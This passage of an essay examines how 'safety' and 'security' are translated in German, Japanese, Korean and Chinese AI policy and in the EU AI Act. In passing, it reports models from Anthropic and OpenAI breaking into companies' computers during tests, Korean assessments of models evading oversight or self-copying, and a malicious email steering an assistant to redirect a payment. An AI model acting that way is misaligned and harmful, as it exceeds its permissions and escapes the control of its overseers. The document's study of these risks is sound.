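Names that describe the work cause less trouble because they can avoid both Sicherheit and the English loanwords. Two of the groups that DIN lists for following up the roadmap have names that do this. One deals with "KI-spezifische Angriffsszenarien & Schutzmaßnahmen" (AI-specific attack scenarios and protective measures), and the other with validating models and assessing risk.

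### Where Sicherheit stands alone

Context often makes clear which meaning of Sicherheit is intended. NKCS's *Verbesserung der Sicherheit, Privatsphäre und Robustheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen* (2025), from Germany's national coordination centre for cybersecurity, summarises a call for European research funding. The German title uses Sicherheit alone for the original's "Security", but the centre explains that the money is for robust models that can withstand attacks, and it prints the English title underneath. The BSI avoids the ambiguity in some of its own titles by writing in English, as in *Security of AI-Systems*, or by using IT-Sicherheit, as in its annual report.

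A survey published in October 2026 is harder to translate. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, and the BSI questioned more than 500 firms with at least 20 employees. TÜV-Verband's *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* reports that, among firms using AI, 52 per cent test applications before deployment "auf Sicherheit und andere Kriterien". The survey's subject is cybersecurity, which favours "security", but the same list of precautions includes human checks on AI output that could do great harm (67 per cent) as well as restricted access rights (64 per cent). The firms may have understood the word in different ways. The German could mean testing for safety, security or both, which would be different findings in English.

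### What "KI-Sicherheit" means to different specialists

For a cybersecurity agency, KI-Sicherheit is first about attackers, but it also covers other risks. In August 2025, inSüdthüringen's *Digitale Souveränität für Deutschland vorerst unerreichbar* asked who was responsible for KI-Sicherheit in Germany, using the term for both unintended harm and manipulation by hackers. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, said her agency had a role because it is responsible for cybersecurity. She named prompt injection as a central question, along with how to stop people from using AI for bad purposes.

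By October 2026, Plattner was also talking about AI that causes harm without anyone directing it to. In Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*, she complains that AI companies pay too little attention to the Sicherheit of their systems, and tells them to prevent uncontrolled attacks by those systems. The obvious translation, "the security of their systems", would suggest attacks on the systems, when she is describing attacks by them. "Safety" fits the AI's effect on its surroundings, although an agent entering a company's computers is plainly a security incident for that company.

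When Germany's new AI institute started work on 31 August 2026, the dpa-AFX report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* illustrated Safety with an autonomous vehicle that detects an obstacle too late. This is a journalist's example, but it matches the engineering sense of the word, which concerns unintended failure. Assurance work on vehicles also has to consider attackers, as with the tampered software update described earlier. The BSI studies AI for recognising traffic signs and holds yearly workshops with the TÜV association and a Fraunhofer institute on how to audit AI in "safety- and security-critical domains". The German Aerospace Center's Institute for AI Safety and Security, whose work includes autonomous mobility, uses both words in its English name.

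Researchers on advanced AI tend to keep the English phrase "AI safety" and apply it to the effects of general-purpose models. *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), uses it for the risks of increasingly capable models and autonomous agents. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, researchers at DFKI want the national institute to go further and cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in employment and policing. Car engineers would be unlikely to use funktionale Sicherheit for some of these concerns, such as a biased recruitment tool.

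### Loanwords and the new German institute

The founding of that institute is a good test of whether loanwords solve the problem. Germany's National Security Council decided to set it up on 8 June 2026. Die Zeit's headline, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), kept Sicherheit, as did dpa-AFX's, *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. Further down, the dpa-AFX article explained that the institute would deal with "KI-Security", meaning protection against attacks, and "KI-Safety", for which the example was a product that doesn't suggest a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film. By August the agency's examples were a car that brakes late and a missed tumour, so the loanword covered harms ranging from a bad recommendation to a death.

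The institute still had no name in June, according to the same report, but trade associations had already given it one. In a press release headed "KI-Sicherheitsinstitut", Bitkom (2026) called it the "AI Security Institute (DE-AISI)". Bitkom wanted a narrow research mandate on threats to national security and technological sovereignty, which suits "Security". The TÜV-Verband welcomed an institute of the same name for different reasons. It hoped for methods of testing the transparency, robustness, Sicherheit and trustworthiness of AI systems, much of which an engineer would call Safety.

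English reports were no more consistent. dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* and Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* describe the same decision. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* has "Safety" in the headline and "Security" in the first sentence.

The official name, announced on 31 August, is AISI Deutschland, in which "SI" stands for "Security and Safety Institute". Two existing authorities form its core. The BSI handles Security, which dpa-AFX explains as protecting AI systems and their data against attack and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, handles Safety, meaning unintended errors. A year earlier, the government had not settled how the two would share responsibility for KI-Sicherheit. With the loanwords, officials could at least describe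 the division, which they could not have done with Sicherheit alone. But the abbreviation has only one S for both words, so a headline with "AISI" is as ambiguous as one with "KI-Sicherheitsinstitut".

Some cases do not clearly belong to either authority. According to dpa-AFX, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real companies' computers during tests, which their developers had not planned. Under the division above, the Bundesnetzagentur handles unintended errors and the BSI handles cyberattacks. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) adds that the council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, while outside proposals would extend the institute's work to chemical, biological and nuclear risks and loss of control. It calls the scope unsettled. Choosing between the words "Safety" and "Security" would not settle the scope,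 because the disagreement is about what the institute should do.

English loanwords work best among specialists who have already agreed on definitions. They are little help in translating laws, because legal drafters prefer German terms. The Swiss ordinance uses Sicherheit and Sicherung, and the German version of the EU AI Act uses Cybersicherheit in the heading of Article 15.

### Mistakes in English translations

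Two English pages seem to contain the wrong word. A glossary from the Industrial Digital Twin Association defines "Security" as a state that covers "functional safety, reliability and IT security". This is a good definition of Sicherheit but not of "security", so the headword is probably a mistranslation. Haufe Akademie's *Cybersecurity authorities publish AI guidelines* puts the heading "Safety as the cornerstone of AI development" above a paragraph on cybersecurity. That paragraph calls cybersecurity a prerequisite for the "security" of AI systems, which is nearly a tautology. "Safety" would make more sense there, so the two words may have been swapped.

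The heading of either page could mislead someone who read nothing else, but an attentive reader can work out the meaning from the surrounding text. There appears to be no documented case of anyone misreading a German AI text because of Sicherheit.

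## Naming AI safety institutes in Japanese and Korean

Japanese writers, like German ones, use English loanwords alongside their own terms. The Japanese government chose loanwords for the name of its institute, the AI Sēfuti Insutityūto (AIセーフティ・インスティテュート), which is "AI Safety Institute" written in Japanese script. The Korean government chose the established Korean word for safety, *anjeon*, for its Ingongjineung Anjeon Yeonguso (인공지능안전연구소).

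| Word | Written | Usual English | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| anzen | 安全 | safety | Also the first half of anzen hoshō |
| anzensei | 安全性 | safety, as a property of something | Common for "AI safety" in government documents |
| anzen hoshō | 安全保障 | national security | Contains the word for safety |
| sēfuti | セーフティ | safety | Often interchangeable with anzensei |
| sekyuriti | セキュリティ | security, especially of computers | Often follows anzensei in a pair |
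| anzen-anshin | 安全・安心 | safety and peace of mind | Can stand for English "safe and secure" |
| anjeon | 안전 (安全) | safety | Broad in AI policy |
| boan | 보안 (保安) | information or site security | The characters of anbo in reverse |
| anbo | 안보 (安保) | national security | Short for anjeon bojang (安全保障) |

The brackets in the last three rows give the Chinese characters that the Korean words come from. Korean has a separate everyday word for each of the three meanings, so it needs no loanwords. Japanese makes nearly the same distinctions with one native word, one native compound and one loanword.

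Anzen-anshin is the hardest term to translate. Anshin is the feeling of being safe, which people may lack even when a bridge is safe to cross. Slides from AISI Japan (2025), the Japanese institute, quote a government strategy with a heading on ensuring the anzen-anshin of AI. The heading covers governance, AI anzensei, false information and intellectual property, so safety in the usual sense (anzensei) is only one item.

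Diplomatic texts use the same pair for a different English phrase. The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in the G7 in 2023, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and the Japanese for the first two adjectives is anzen-anshin. "Secure" thus becomes anshin, "peace of mind". A Japanese reader could misread this as a promise to reassure the public and miss the duty to protect systems against attackers.

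Japanese translators can separate the two terms more clearly by using anzensei for "safety" and sekyuriti for "security". The Japanese press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report does this for an Indian minister's two priorities, but it gives Yoshua Bengio's hope as a future that is anzen and anshin. His English was probably "safe and secure", in which case the release translates "security" in two ways.

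### Japan's loanword

Japan founded its institute on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body. The economy ministry's English notice, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), gives growing international interest in AI safety as the reason. The Cabinet Office's (内閣府) founding paper, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), adds that Japan was acting "like the US and UK". Neither document explains why the name uses the loanword セーフティ ("safety").

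Officials most likely copied the name of the British and American institutes. They transliterated "institute" as well as "safety", although Japanese has an ordinary word for a research institute, kenkyūjo. If they had only wanted to avoid anzen, they could have written "AI sēfuti kenkyūjo".

Two other explanations are possible but have less support. The loanword distinguishes the name from anzen hoshō (national security), but few Japanese readers would confuse anzen alone with that. It may also have suited an institute whose scope was still open, because a new word carries fewer expectations than anzen, which people also associate with factories and roads. *AIと規制について*, by the institute's deputy director, Hiramoto (平本, 2024), described in July 2024 a scope that the institute would set flexibly in response to developments at home and abroad, drawing on topics from social impact and governance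 to systems and content.

Sēfuti and anzensei refer to the same concept. In the sentence announcing the institute, the Cabinet Office uses anzensei twice for the subject of AI safety and sēfuti only in the institute's name. In its annual report for 2024, AISI Japan says it supports the government's work on AI sēfuti, then describes that work as securing the anzensei of AI. The British summit of 2023 is called the AI Sēfuti Summit in the institute's slides and the AI Anzensei Summit in a later Cabinet Office comparison of institutes. An English translator can use "safety" for both words, and would mislead readers by translating them differently.

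The summary of AISI Japan's evaluation guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版)概要* (2026), comes closer to defining sēfuti. It describes concern about malicious use, mistaken use and inaccurate output as concern about "so-called" AI sēfuti, which is the broad sense of "AI safety" from the 2023 summit. "So-called" (iwayuru) probably just marks the term as imported here, since the word isn't necessarily sceptical in Japanese.

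The question of how to translate the name may not arise in conversation, because people use the abbreviation. When Anthropic's representatives visited Prime Minister Takaichi in October 2025, she thanked the company for cooperating with "AISI" on anzen. The Cabinet Office's account of the visit gives the pronunciation as Eishī, which contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "institute".

### Korea's anjeon and the AI Basic Act

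Korea's institute dates from November 2024, according to Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research body. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports that the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed at the time that it was not a regulator.

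There seems to be no official explanation of the Korean name either, but the choice is unsurprising. Koreans were already using anjeon to translate the names of foreign institutes. In July 2024, before Korea had its own institute, the government-backed software policy institute SPRi published *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024), which calls the British, American and Japanese bodies AI anjeon yeonguso, replacing the loanword in the Japanese name. Korean officials also had little reason to borrow "safety" from English, because boan and anbo were available for the other meanings.

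Anjeon is a familiar word, but it can be vague when applied to AI. In *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, Yu, Noh and Cho (유, 노, 조) complain that people confuse AI anjeon with reliability, ethics, robustness and responsible AI. They ask whether it covers only technical matters or also what companies owe to society. Two of the three work at the Korean institute, so even some of its own researchers did not think the word in its name was self-explanatory.

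The AI Basic Act partly resolves their question. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD's policy database. The institute is therefore older than its legal basis. Article 12, which Kim (김, 2025) reproduces on a slide in *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식*, allows the science minister to operate the institute. It also defines "AI anjeon" as a state in which the people's lives, bodies, property and so on are protected from risks that may arise in connection with AI, and in which an AI society keeps its basis of trust.

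This definition depends on who gets hurt and leaves out intent. The faulty and the tampered car updates discussed earlier would therefore both fall under AI anjeon, although Lin and colleagues would class only the first as safety. A stolen model might count if "the people's" property includes a company's, but otherwise only if the thief then harms someone. The clause on trust broadens the definition further, perhaps to include a biased recruitment tool that injures nobody.

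Article 12 then lists six kinds of work for the institute:

1. defining and analysing risks
2. research on policy
3. research on criteria and methods for evaluation
4. research on technology and standards
5. international exchange and cooperation
6. support for securing the anjeonseong of AI systems under Article 32

Neither boan nor anbo appears in the list. Anjeonseong (안전성), in the last item, corresponds to the same Chinese characters as Japanese anzensei and means safety as a property of a system. The Act therefore has separate words for a protected state of society and a property of a system, and "safety" is the natural English for both. A translator could write "AI safety" for the first and "the safety of AI systems" for the second.

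Kim's slide also puts AI anjeon, AI boan and national anbo next to each other, with the English for each. It seems to describe anjeon as a "state" of protection and trust, boan in terms of the "cause" of a risk, and anbo in terms of how far the effects reach. The slide has no further explanation, so this pairing is an interpretation. If it is right, the same risk can fall under all three terms. For example, if an attacker used AI to shut down a power grid, people would lose their protection, the cause would be an attack, and the effects would reach the whole country.

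Kim also marks three types of risk on the slide: defective AI, malicious use of AI, and social or systemic risks. They closely follow the categories of the International AI Safety Report, which he sets out on the next slide. That slide lists bias and loss of control under malfunctions, and cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons under malicious use.

### The names and the work

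Both institutes do more than a reader with only the engineering definition of safety would expect.

| Subject | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and errors | Inaccurate output, in the evaluation guide | Defective AI, in Kim's account of the institute |
| Misuse | Malicious use, in the guide; technology against disinformation, in the founding tasks | Models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons |
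| Cybersecurity | A study of AI and cybersecurity, in the founding tasks | Tests with hacking exercises; a workshop on AI boan |
| National security | Security and defence bodies take part, but the founding tasks do not name the subject | A task of its own |

Korea's institute is more explicit about national security. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*, its staff collect information on AI risks from a national security perspective, assess weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure, and develop countermeasures. The team responsible belongs to the policy and international section (Korea AISI's *Organization*). The institute's safety work also includes loss of control, since it assesses whether models could evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission (Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*).

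This is compatible with the AI Basic Act, which does not apply to AI for defence or national security purposes. That exclusion concerns AI that the state builds for those purposes, whereas the institute can study how anyone's AI might endanger the country. ZDNet Korea's *군사용 AI 법적 공백 메운다* reports that a defence quality agency began planning a separate AI anjeon organisation for military AI in March 2026. The agency wants it to help prevent malfunctions and bias in weapons. Anjeon keeps its ordinary meaning even in this military context, so it should be translated as "defence AI safety" rather than "defence AI security".

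Ten ministries and agencies take part in the work of Japan's AI safety institute, including the National Security Secretariat, the cybersecurity centre, the police and the defence ministry. Their participation shows that the government expected the subject to matter to them, but not that the institute does national security work, since the education ministry also takes part.

In February 2026 Korea's anjeon institute held a workshop on AI boan with two American research organisations, RAND and MITRE. It covered computer security topics, such as encrypting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and stopping a malicious email from making an assistant redirect a payment. ZDNet Korea's *"AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"* describes the aim as managing risk in a way that centres on anjeon but also includes boan and national anbo. The institute apparently treats boan as one of the means to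 anjeon.

Specialists in attacks prefer boan as the main term. When Korea University opened an institute in April 2026, it chose the name AI Boan Yeonguso, which differs by one word from the short form of the state institute's name. Its plans, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *고려대 AI보안연구소 출범*, include work on back doors, jailbreaks and the copying of models, but also on deepfakes and ways to check that people can control an AI. The two institutes share some problems, and their names mainly reflect their different starting points.

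In political usage, anjeon has a looser meaning than boan or anbo. In September 2026 the national AI strategy committee promised to make boan a basic principle from a model's development to its operation, and mentioned national anbo separately in connection with military AI (Park (박, 2026), in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*). A month later a lawmaker compared more than 6 trillion won planned for AI performance and infrastructure with less than 30 billion for AI anjeon and trust. The newspaper report, Park (박, 2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데*, links the case for more anjeon money to both hacking and agents that escape human control. The obvious translation, "AI safety budget", could suggest that the money is unrelated to hacking.

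### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither institute changed its name when Britain and the United States renamed theirs in 2025. Japan's institute still used the loanword on its evaluation guide of 7 July 2026. Jung (정, 2026) visited Korea's institute for *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, published on 11 October 2026, and used its original name. The international network of such institutes did drop "safety" from its title, as Kim confirmed in December 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). In the same interview, he said he was preparing a national "AI safety" plan, so he evidently did not feel bound to drop the word in Korea.

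The main formal change to the Korean institute was its new legal basis. In Japan, the concern was resources. The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at the Japanese institute, some of them shared with other bodies, compared with about 200 at the British one. In January 2026 the economy ministry proposed drastically strengthening the institute because shortages of staff and money had left its functions in "anzensei and sekyuriti" (safety and security) inadequate (METI (経済産業省), *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026)). The institute's name mentions only safety, but the ministry treats both as its job.

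Strengthening the institute then became an item in the revision of Japan's AI Basic Plan, with three working group meetings in February and March (Cabinet Office, April 2026). The June draft emphasised misuse and cyberattacks that exploit AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The institute's name did not change, but these documents suggest that security was taking up more of the government's attention. However, security was already among the institute's founding tasks, and a draft plan does not give it a new mandate.

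### The names in English and Chinese

Translating the names literally, first into English and then into Chinese, shows where the distinctions disappear. The table also includes Korea University's institute for comparison.

| Original | Literal English | Chinese | English from the Chinese alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIセーフティ・インスティテュート | AI Safety Institute | 人工智能安全研究所 | AI Safety or Security Research Institute |
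| 인공지능안전연구소 | AI Safety Research Institute | 人工智能安全研究所 | AI Safety or Security Research Institute |
| AI보안연구소 | AI Security Research Institute | 人工智能安全研究所 | AI Safety or Security Research Institute |

English translations of the names distinguish safety from security but don't show that Japan chose a loanword. Little is lost, because sēfuti and anzensei mean much the same in this field. Chinese translations lose more, because all three names become "AI anquan research institute", and a translator working back into English has to guess whether anquan means safety or security. Adding the country distinguishes the Japanese institute from the two Korean ones, but the Korean institutes can then be told apart only by their hosts.

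Converting Korean words into Chinese character by character works for anjeon, which becomes anquan, though anquan can mean either safety or security. It fails for boan and anbo. Boan becomes bao'an (保安), which in modern Chinese usually means a security guard. Anbo, which means national security in Korean, becomes anbao (安保), the word that Zhao proposes as the Chinese technical term for security. If Zhao's proposal caught on, a Chinese engineer who saw the characters for anbo might think a text about geopolitics was about protecting computers.

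Whole phrases are also hard to translate into English. In the headline on the February workshop, AI boan is both innovation and anbo. "AI security is innovation and security" reads like a mistake, and an English editor would have to add "national" before the second "security" to make the meaning clear. Similarly, one of three scenarios in Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) is a divided world with "anbo-first AI anjeon". Readers could take "security-first AI safety" to be about hackers, and in Chinese the phrase becomes "anquan-first AI anquan" unless the translator writes guojia anquan (national security) for anbo.

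The Korean institute has faced this problem in the other direction. In March 2026 it published an official Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which its own experts prepared with particular attention to consistent terms (Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026)). The title uses anjeon for "safety". A Korean translator has to choose between boan and anbo each time the English has "security" without "national". The Korean text can therefore be more specific than its source, and a wrong choice would be hard to notice without the English beside it.

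## Comparing the language versions of the EU AI Act

The EU published the AI Act in its Official Journal in 24 languages, and did the same with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended it. All 24 versions are authentic and have full legal force, so none is legally the original. A company therefore cannot dismiss an awkward French phrase as a bad translation or assume that the English version settles a dispute, even though officials usually draft EU laws in English.

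Someone who looks up the amended Act will probably open a consolidated text, which merges the original with later changes. According to the notice at the top of the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), such a text is only for documentation and has no legal effect. A translator who needs an exact quotation has to take it from the Official Journal.

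### How the Court of Justice handles differences

A regulation has to mean the same thing in every member state, so the EU Court of Justice needs a method for resolving differences between language versions. It set out the basis of that method in 1969, in *Stauder v City of Ulm*. A European Commission decision had let member states sell cheap butter to people on welfare. Two of the decision's four language versions, including the German, required buyers to show a coupon with their name on it. The other two only required the coupon to refer to the buyer, so a number would do. Erich Stauder, a German who qualified for the butter, objected to revealing his name. The Court compared all four versions instead of reading the German one in isolation, considered what the Commission wanted to achieve, and chose the more lenient meaning because that was enough for the scheme to work.

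Later judgments developed this method. In *Bouchereau* (1977), the case of a French worker who faced deportation from Britain after a drugs conviction, the Court held that where versions differ, it must interpret them by the purpose and general scheme of the rules. In *CILFIT* (1982), it called the versions "equally authentic" and added that a legal term in EU law need not mean what it means in national law. In *EMU Tabac* (1998), companies that helped British smokers buy cheaper tobacco from Luxembourg wanted the Court to disregard the Danish and Greek versions, which most clearly contradicted their case. The Court refused, because a version's weight does not depend on how many people speak the language.

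For someone reading the AI Act, the method comes down to four steps:

1. Compare the provision in several languages, giving each version the same weight.
2. If the versions differ, or the words allow more than one meaning, ask what the rules are for.
3. Check which meaning fits the other articles and the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law.
4. Apply one meaning in every member state.

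Recitals help with the third step, but they cannot override an article, because the Court held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they have no binding force. For the first step, the Court accepted in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021) that a national supreme court need not examine all 24 versions but must consider the differences it knows about, especially those the parties have pointed out.

Interpreting a law by comparing its language versions is hard on people who read only one of them. Stauder gained from the comparison, but a court could use the same reasoning to hold a company to a duty that the version in its own language does not clearly state.

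Lawmakers can also correct a version themselves. In October 2025, a corrigendum (European Union, 2025) changed the German wording of Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. The English version refers to "operators", which Article 3 defines to include providers, importers, distributors and deployers. The German version used Betreiber, the Act's word for deployers alone (Medienanstalt RLP, 2025), until the corrigendum replaced it with the broader term Akteure. Before the correction, a German manufacturer could have thought the exemption protected its customers but not itself.

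### The Act's terms in four languages

The table compares the key words in five passages. Dutch is useful here because it has separate words for safety (veiligheid) and protection against attack (beveiliging).

| Passage | English | French | German | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(14) | safety component | composant de sécurité | Sicherheitsbauteil | veiligheidscomponent |
| Article 15, heading | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | exactitude, robustesse et cybersécurité | Genauigkeit, Robustheit und Cybersicherheit | nauwkeurigheid, robuustheid en cyberbeveiliging |
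| Recital 27 | technical robustness and safety | robustesse technique et sécurité | technische Robustheit und Sicherheit | technische robuustheid en veiligheid |
| Article 2(3) | national security | sécurité nationale | nationale Sicherheit | nationale veiligheid |
| Article 55(1)(d) | cybersecurity | cybersécurité | Cybersicherheit | cyberbeveiliging |

French uses sécurité in every row, and German uses Sicherheit. The prefix "cyber" gives both languages a distinct term for protecting computer systems, so a French reader can tell that Article 15 concerns something other than a composant de sécurité. But both languages use the same word for safety and national security, adding only "national" to distinguish them. Dutch does too, although it has a separate word for protection against attack.

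The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's 68 definitions, including "risk" and "safety component", but none for safety, security, robustness or cybersecurity. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 does define cybersecurity, as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. Those threats include events as well as deliberate actions, so in EU law generally, cybersecurity is not limited to protection against attackers.

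Article 15 of the AI Act is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers can achieve robustness with backups or fail-safe plans. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers unauthorised third parties exploiting a system's vulnerabilities, for example by tampering with its training data. The article distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the problem, much as Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security.

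Recital 27 does not follow that division. It takes its principles from a Commission expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, and its "technical robustness and safety" includes both minimising unintended harm and resilience against attempts to alter a system so that third parties can use it unlawfully. The French and German words easily cover both, but an English reader who expects "safety" to exclude attacks might miss part of the meaning here.

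Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. Their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Using plain *sécurité* in French because this duty extends to buildings and hardware would lose the only distinction in the French text. Stopping users from abusing a model that works normally falls mainly under the article's separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55. Both articles require cybersecurity, but only Article 15 mentions robustness.

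Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does apply to AI used to prevent threats to "public security", which Article 3 includes in its definition of law enforcement. If a summary of the German text shortens both "national security" and "public security" purposes to Sicherheitszwecke ("safety or security purposes"), readers can no longer tell which uses the Act covers. The adjective also matters in the definition of systemic risk, which lists effects on "public health, safety, public security". In German, the last two terms differ only by the word for "public".

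French also has the word *sûreté*, which enters the Act through aviation law. The Act's final chapter amends older laws for particular industries. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* shows that Article 102 concerns "security equipment" under a regulation on airports and airlines, while Article 104 concerns "safety components" in motorcycles and similar vehicles. The aviation regulation's French title uses *sûreté* for security, following that industry's usage. Elsewhere, the Act generally uses *sécurité* for safety. For example, recital 7 in the French version (European Union, 2024) lists "la santé, la sécurité et les droits fondamentaux" (health, safety and fundamental rights).

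### Is a component that blocks attackers a "safety component"?

Suppose a lift has an AI filter on its network connection. The filter reads each command on its way to the controller and drops any that seem to come from an attacker. The provider sells the filter only for that purpose.

Whether the filter is a safety component affects how much regulation it faces. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, and an outside body has to assess that product before sale. From 2 August 2028, providers of these systems must meet the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, documentation and accuracy.

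A German engineer could reasonably call the filter a Sicherheitsbauteil, and a French one could call it a composant de sécurité, because both terms fit a firewall in ordinary technical language. The English "safety component" and the Dutch veiligheidscomponent fit it less well. The French and German terms are compatible with both the narrower and the wider meaning, so the versions do not really conflict. The Court would have to find the answer in the rest of the definition and its context, not in the number of versions that favour each reading.

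A component is a safety component under Article 3(14) if it "fulfils a safety function", or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, whether a component fulfils a safety function depends on whether its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The examples, none of which involves an attacker, include a camera that stops a robot when someone comes near and a system that detects worn parts.

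The definition arguably still covers the filter. An attacker who can send commands to a lift might move it while someone is stepping out. Blocking the command prevents the injury, and the definition does not depend on whether a fault or a person caused the danger. The Commission also counts supervising another system that performs a safety function, and a provider could describe a filter in front of the brake controller that way.

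But this provider's stated purpose is to keep intruders out. The filter is also meant to stop intruders who only want to copy data or display a rude message in the cabin. Passengers' safety is one of the benefits, but not the stated purpose. If the provider promised in its sales material to prevent injuries from forged commands, the argument for a safety function would be much stronger.

The best evidence against including the filter is Recital 55, under which components intended solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components. In French, a component intended only for cybersécurité is not a composant de sécurité, which sounds contradictory unless the reader knows that sécurité means safety in the second term. The German terms Cybersicherheit and Sicherheitsbauteil create the same problem.

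Lawmakers seem to have regarded cybersecurity as a separate subject throughout the Act. It has a single definition of "safety component" for lifts and critical infrastructure, and it would be odd if the same filter counted as one in a lift but not in a waterworks. A lawyer could still object that the recital has no bearing on lifts, because it is about critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. Its description of safety components is also narrower than Article 3's, because it leaves out parts that a system needs to function.

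The remaining possibility is that the filter's own failure endangers people. If it misses an attack, the lift is about as exposed as it would be without a filter, and nobody gets hurt unless an attacker also acts. Treating every missed attack as a danger to health would make most cybersecurity components of dangerous machines count as safety components and leave recital 55 with little effect. If the filter instead blocks a genuine emergency stop, it endangers passengers directly, even without an attacker. The Commission gives a similar example of a system that times lift doors to improve efficiency but could injure someone if it malfunctions.

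A filter that blocks only attackers, and cannot interfere with commands that protect people, is probably not a safety component. A filter that could block an emergency stop probably is one, whatever its provider calls it, because a recital cannot narrow the article's definition. A German or French reader who relied on the term alone might get the first case wrong, though no identifiable reader appears to have done so.

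The lift's maker may need the filter even when it falls outside the definition. If another AI system in the lift is high-risk, Article 15 requires that system to withstand attacks, and a filter may help it do so.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union amended the definition in July 2026 because, according to the new recital 7, the old one was not clear enough and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The new definition is close to the Commission's explanation of the old one, so the answer on the lift filter stays the same but has firmer support.

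New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Cybersecurity components still have to meet the definition, although one could argue that lawmakers meant to include them because cybersecurity is not on this list. The next paragraph confirms that a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a filter that can block an emergency stop still qualifies.

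Another change may matter more in practice. Under the amended Article 6, if a product needs an outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, that assessment no longer counts towards making its AI high-risk. The text gives radio interference as an example of such a risk, but its wording seems wide enough to cover cybersecurity. If so, a component of a product that needs the assessment only because of cybersecurity would not be high-risk by this route, even if it met the definition.

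The amendments also strengthen the view that cybersecurity is a separate subject. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system automatically counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on digital products. There is no equivalent rule for accuracy or robustness.

Elsewhere in the same amendments, "safety" has a wider meaning. A new ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It can apply even to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". Suggested measures include training the model to refuse requests and filtering its output. Much of this protects against people who want the images, so a translator who concluded from Article 3 that "safety" in the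 Act always means accident prevention would get this provision wrong.

The meaning of "misuse" has also widened. Providers' measures have to take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which according to recital 12 includes people circumventing the safeguards. The German definition in Article 3 uses Fehlanwendung, literally "wrong application". The word fits careless use of a machine better than deliberate tricking of a filter, which German would normally call Missbrauch (abuse). In both languages, the definition requires only a use that departs from the system's intended purpose, so it can include deliberate abuse, but a reader who relies on the everyday sense of Fehlanwendung could miss this.

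### The Code of Practice

In July 2025, independent experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and "Safety and Security". The last is for providers of models with systemic risk.

A French Sénat document calls the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice the *code de bonnes pratiques en matière d'IA à usage général*. The German version of the Act uses *Praxisleitfäden* for codes of practice and *Verhaltenskodizes* only for codes of conduct, which are a different instrument. German articles often call the Code a *Verhaltenskodex*, though, so a search for it should include both words.

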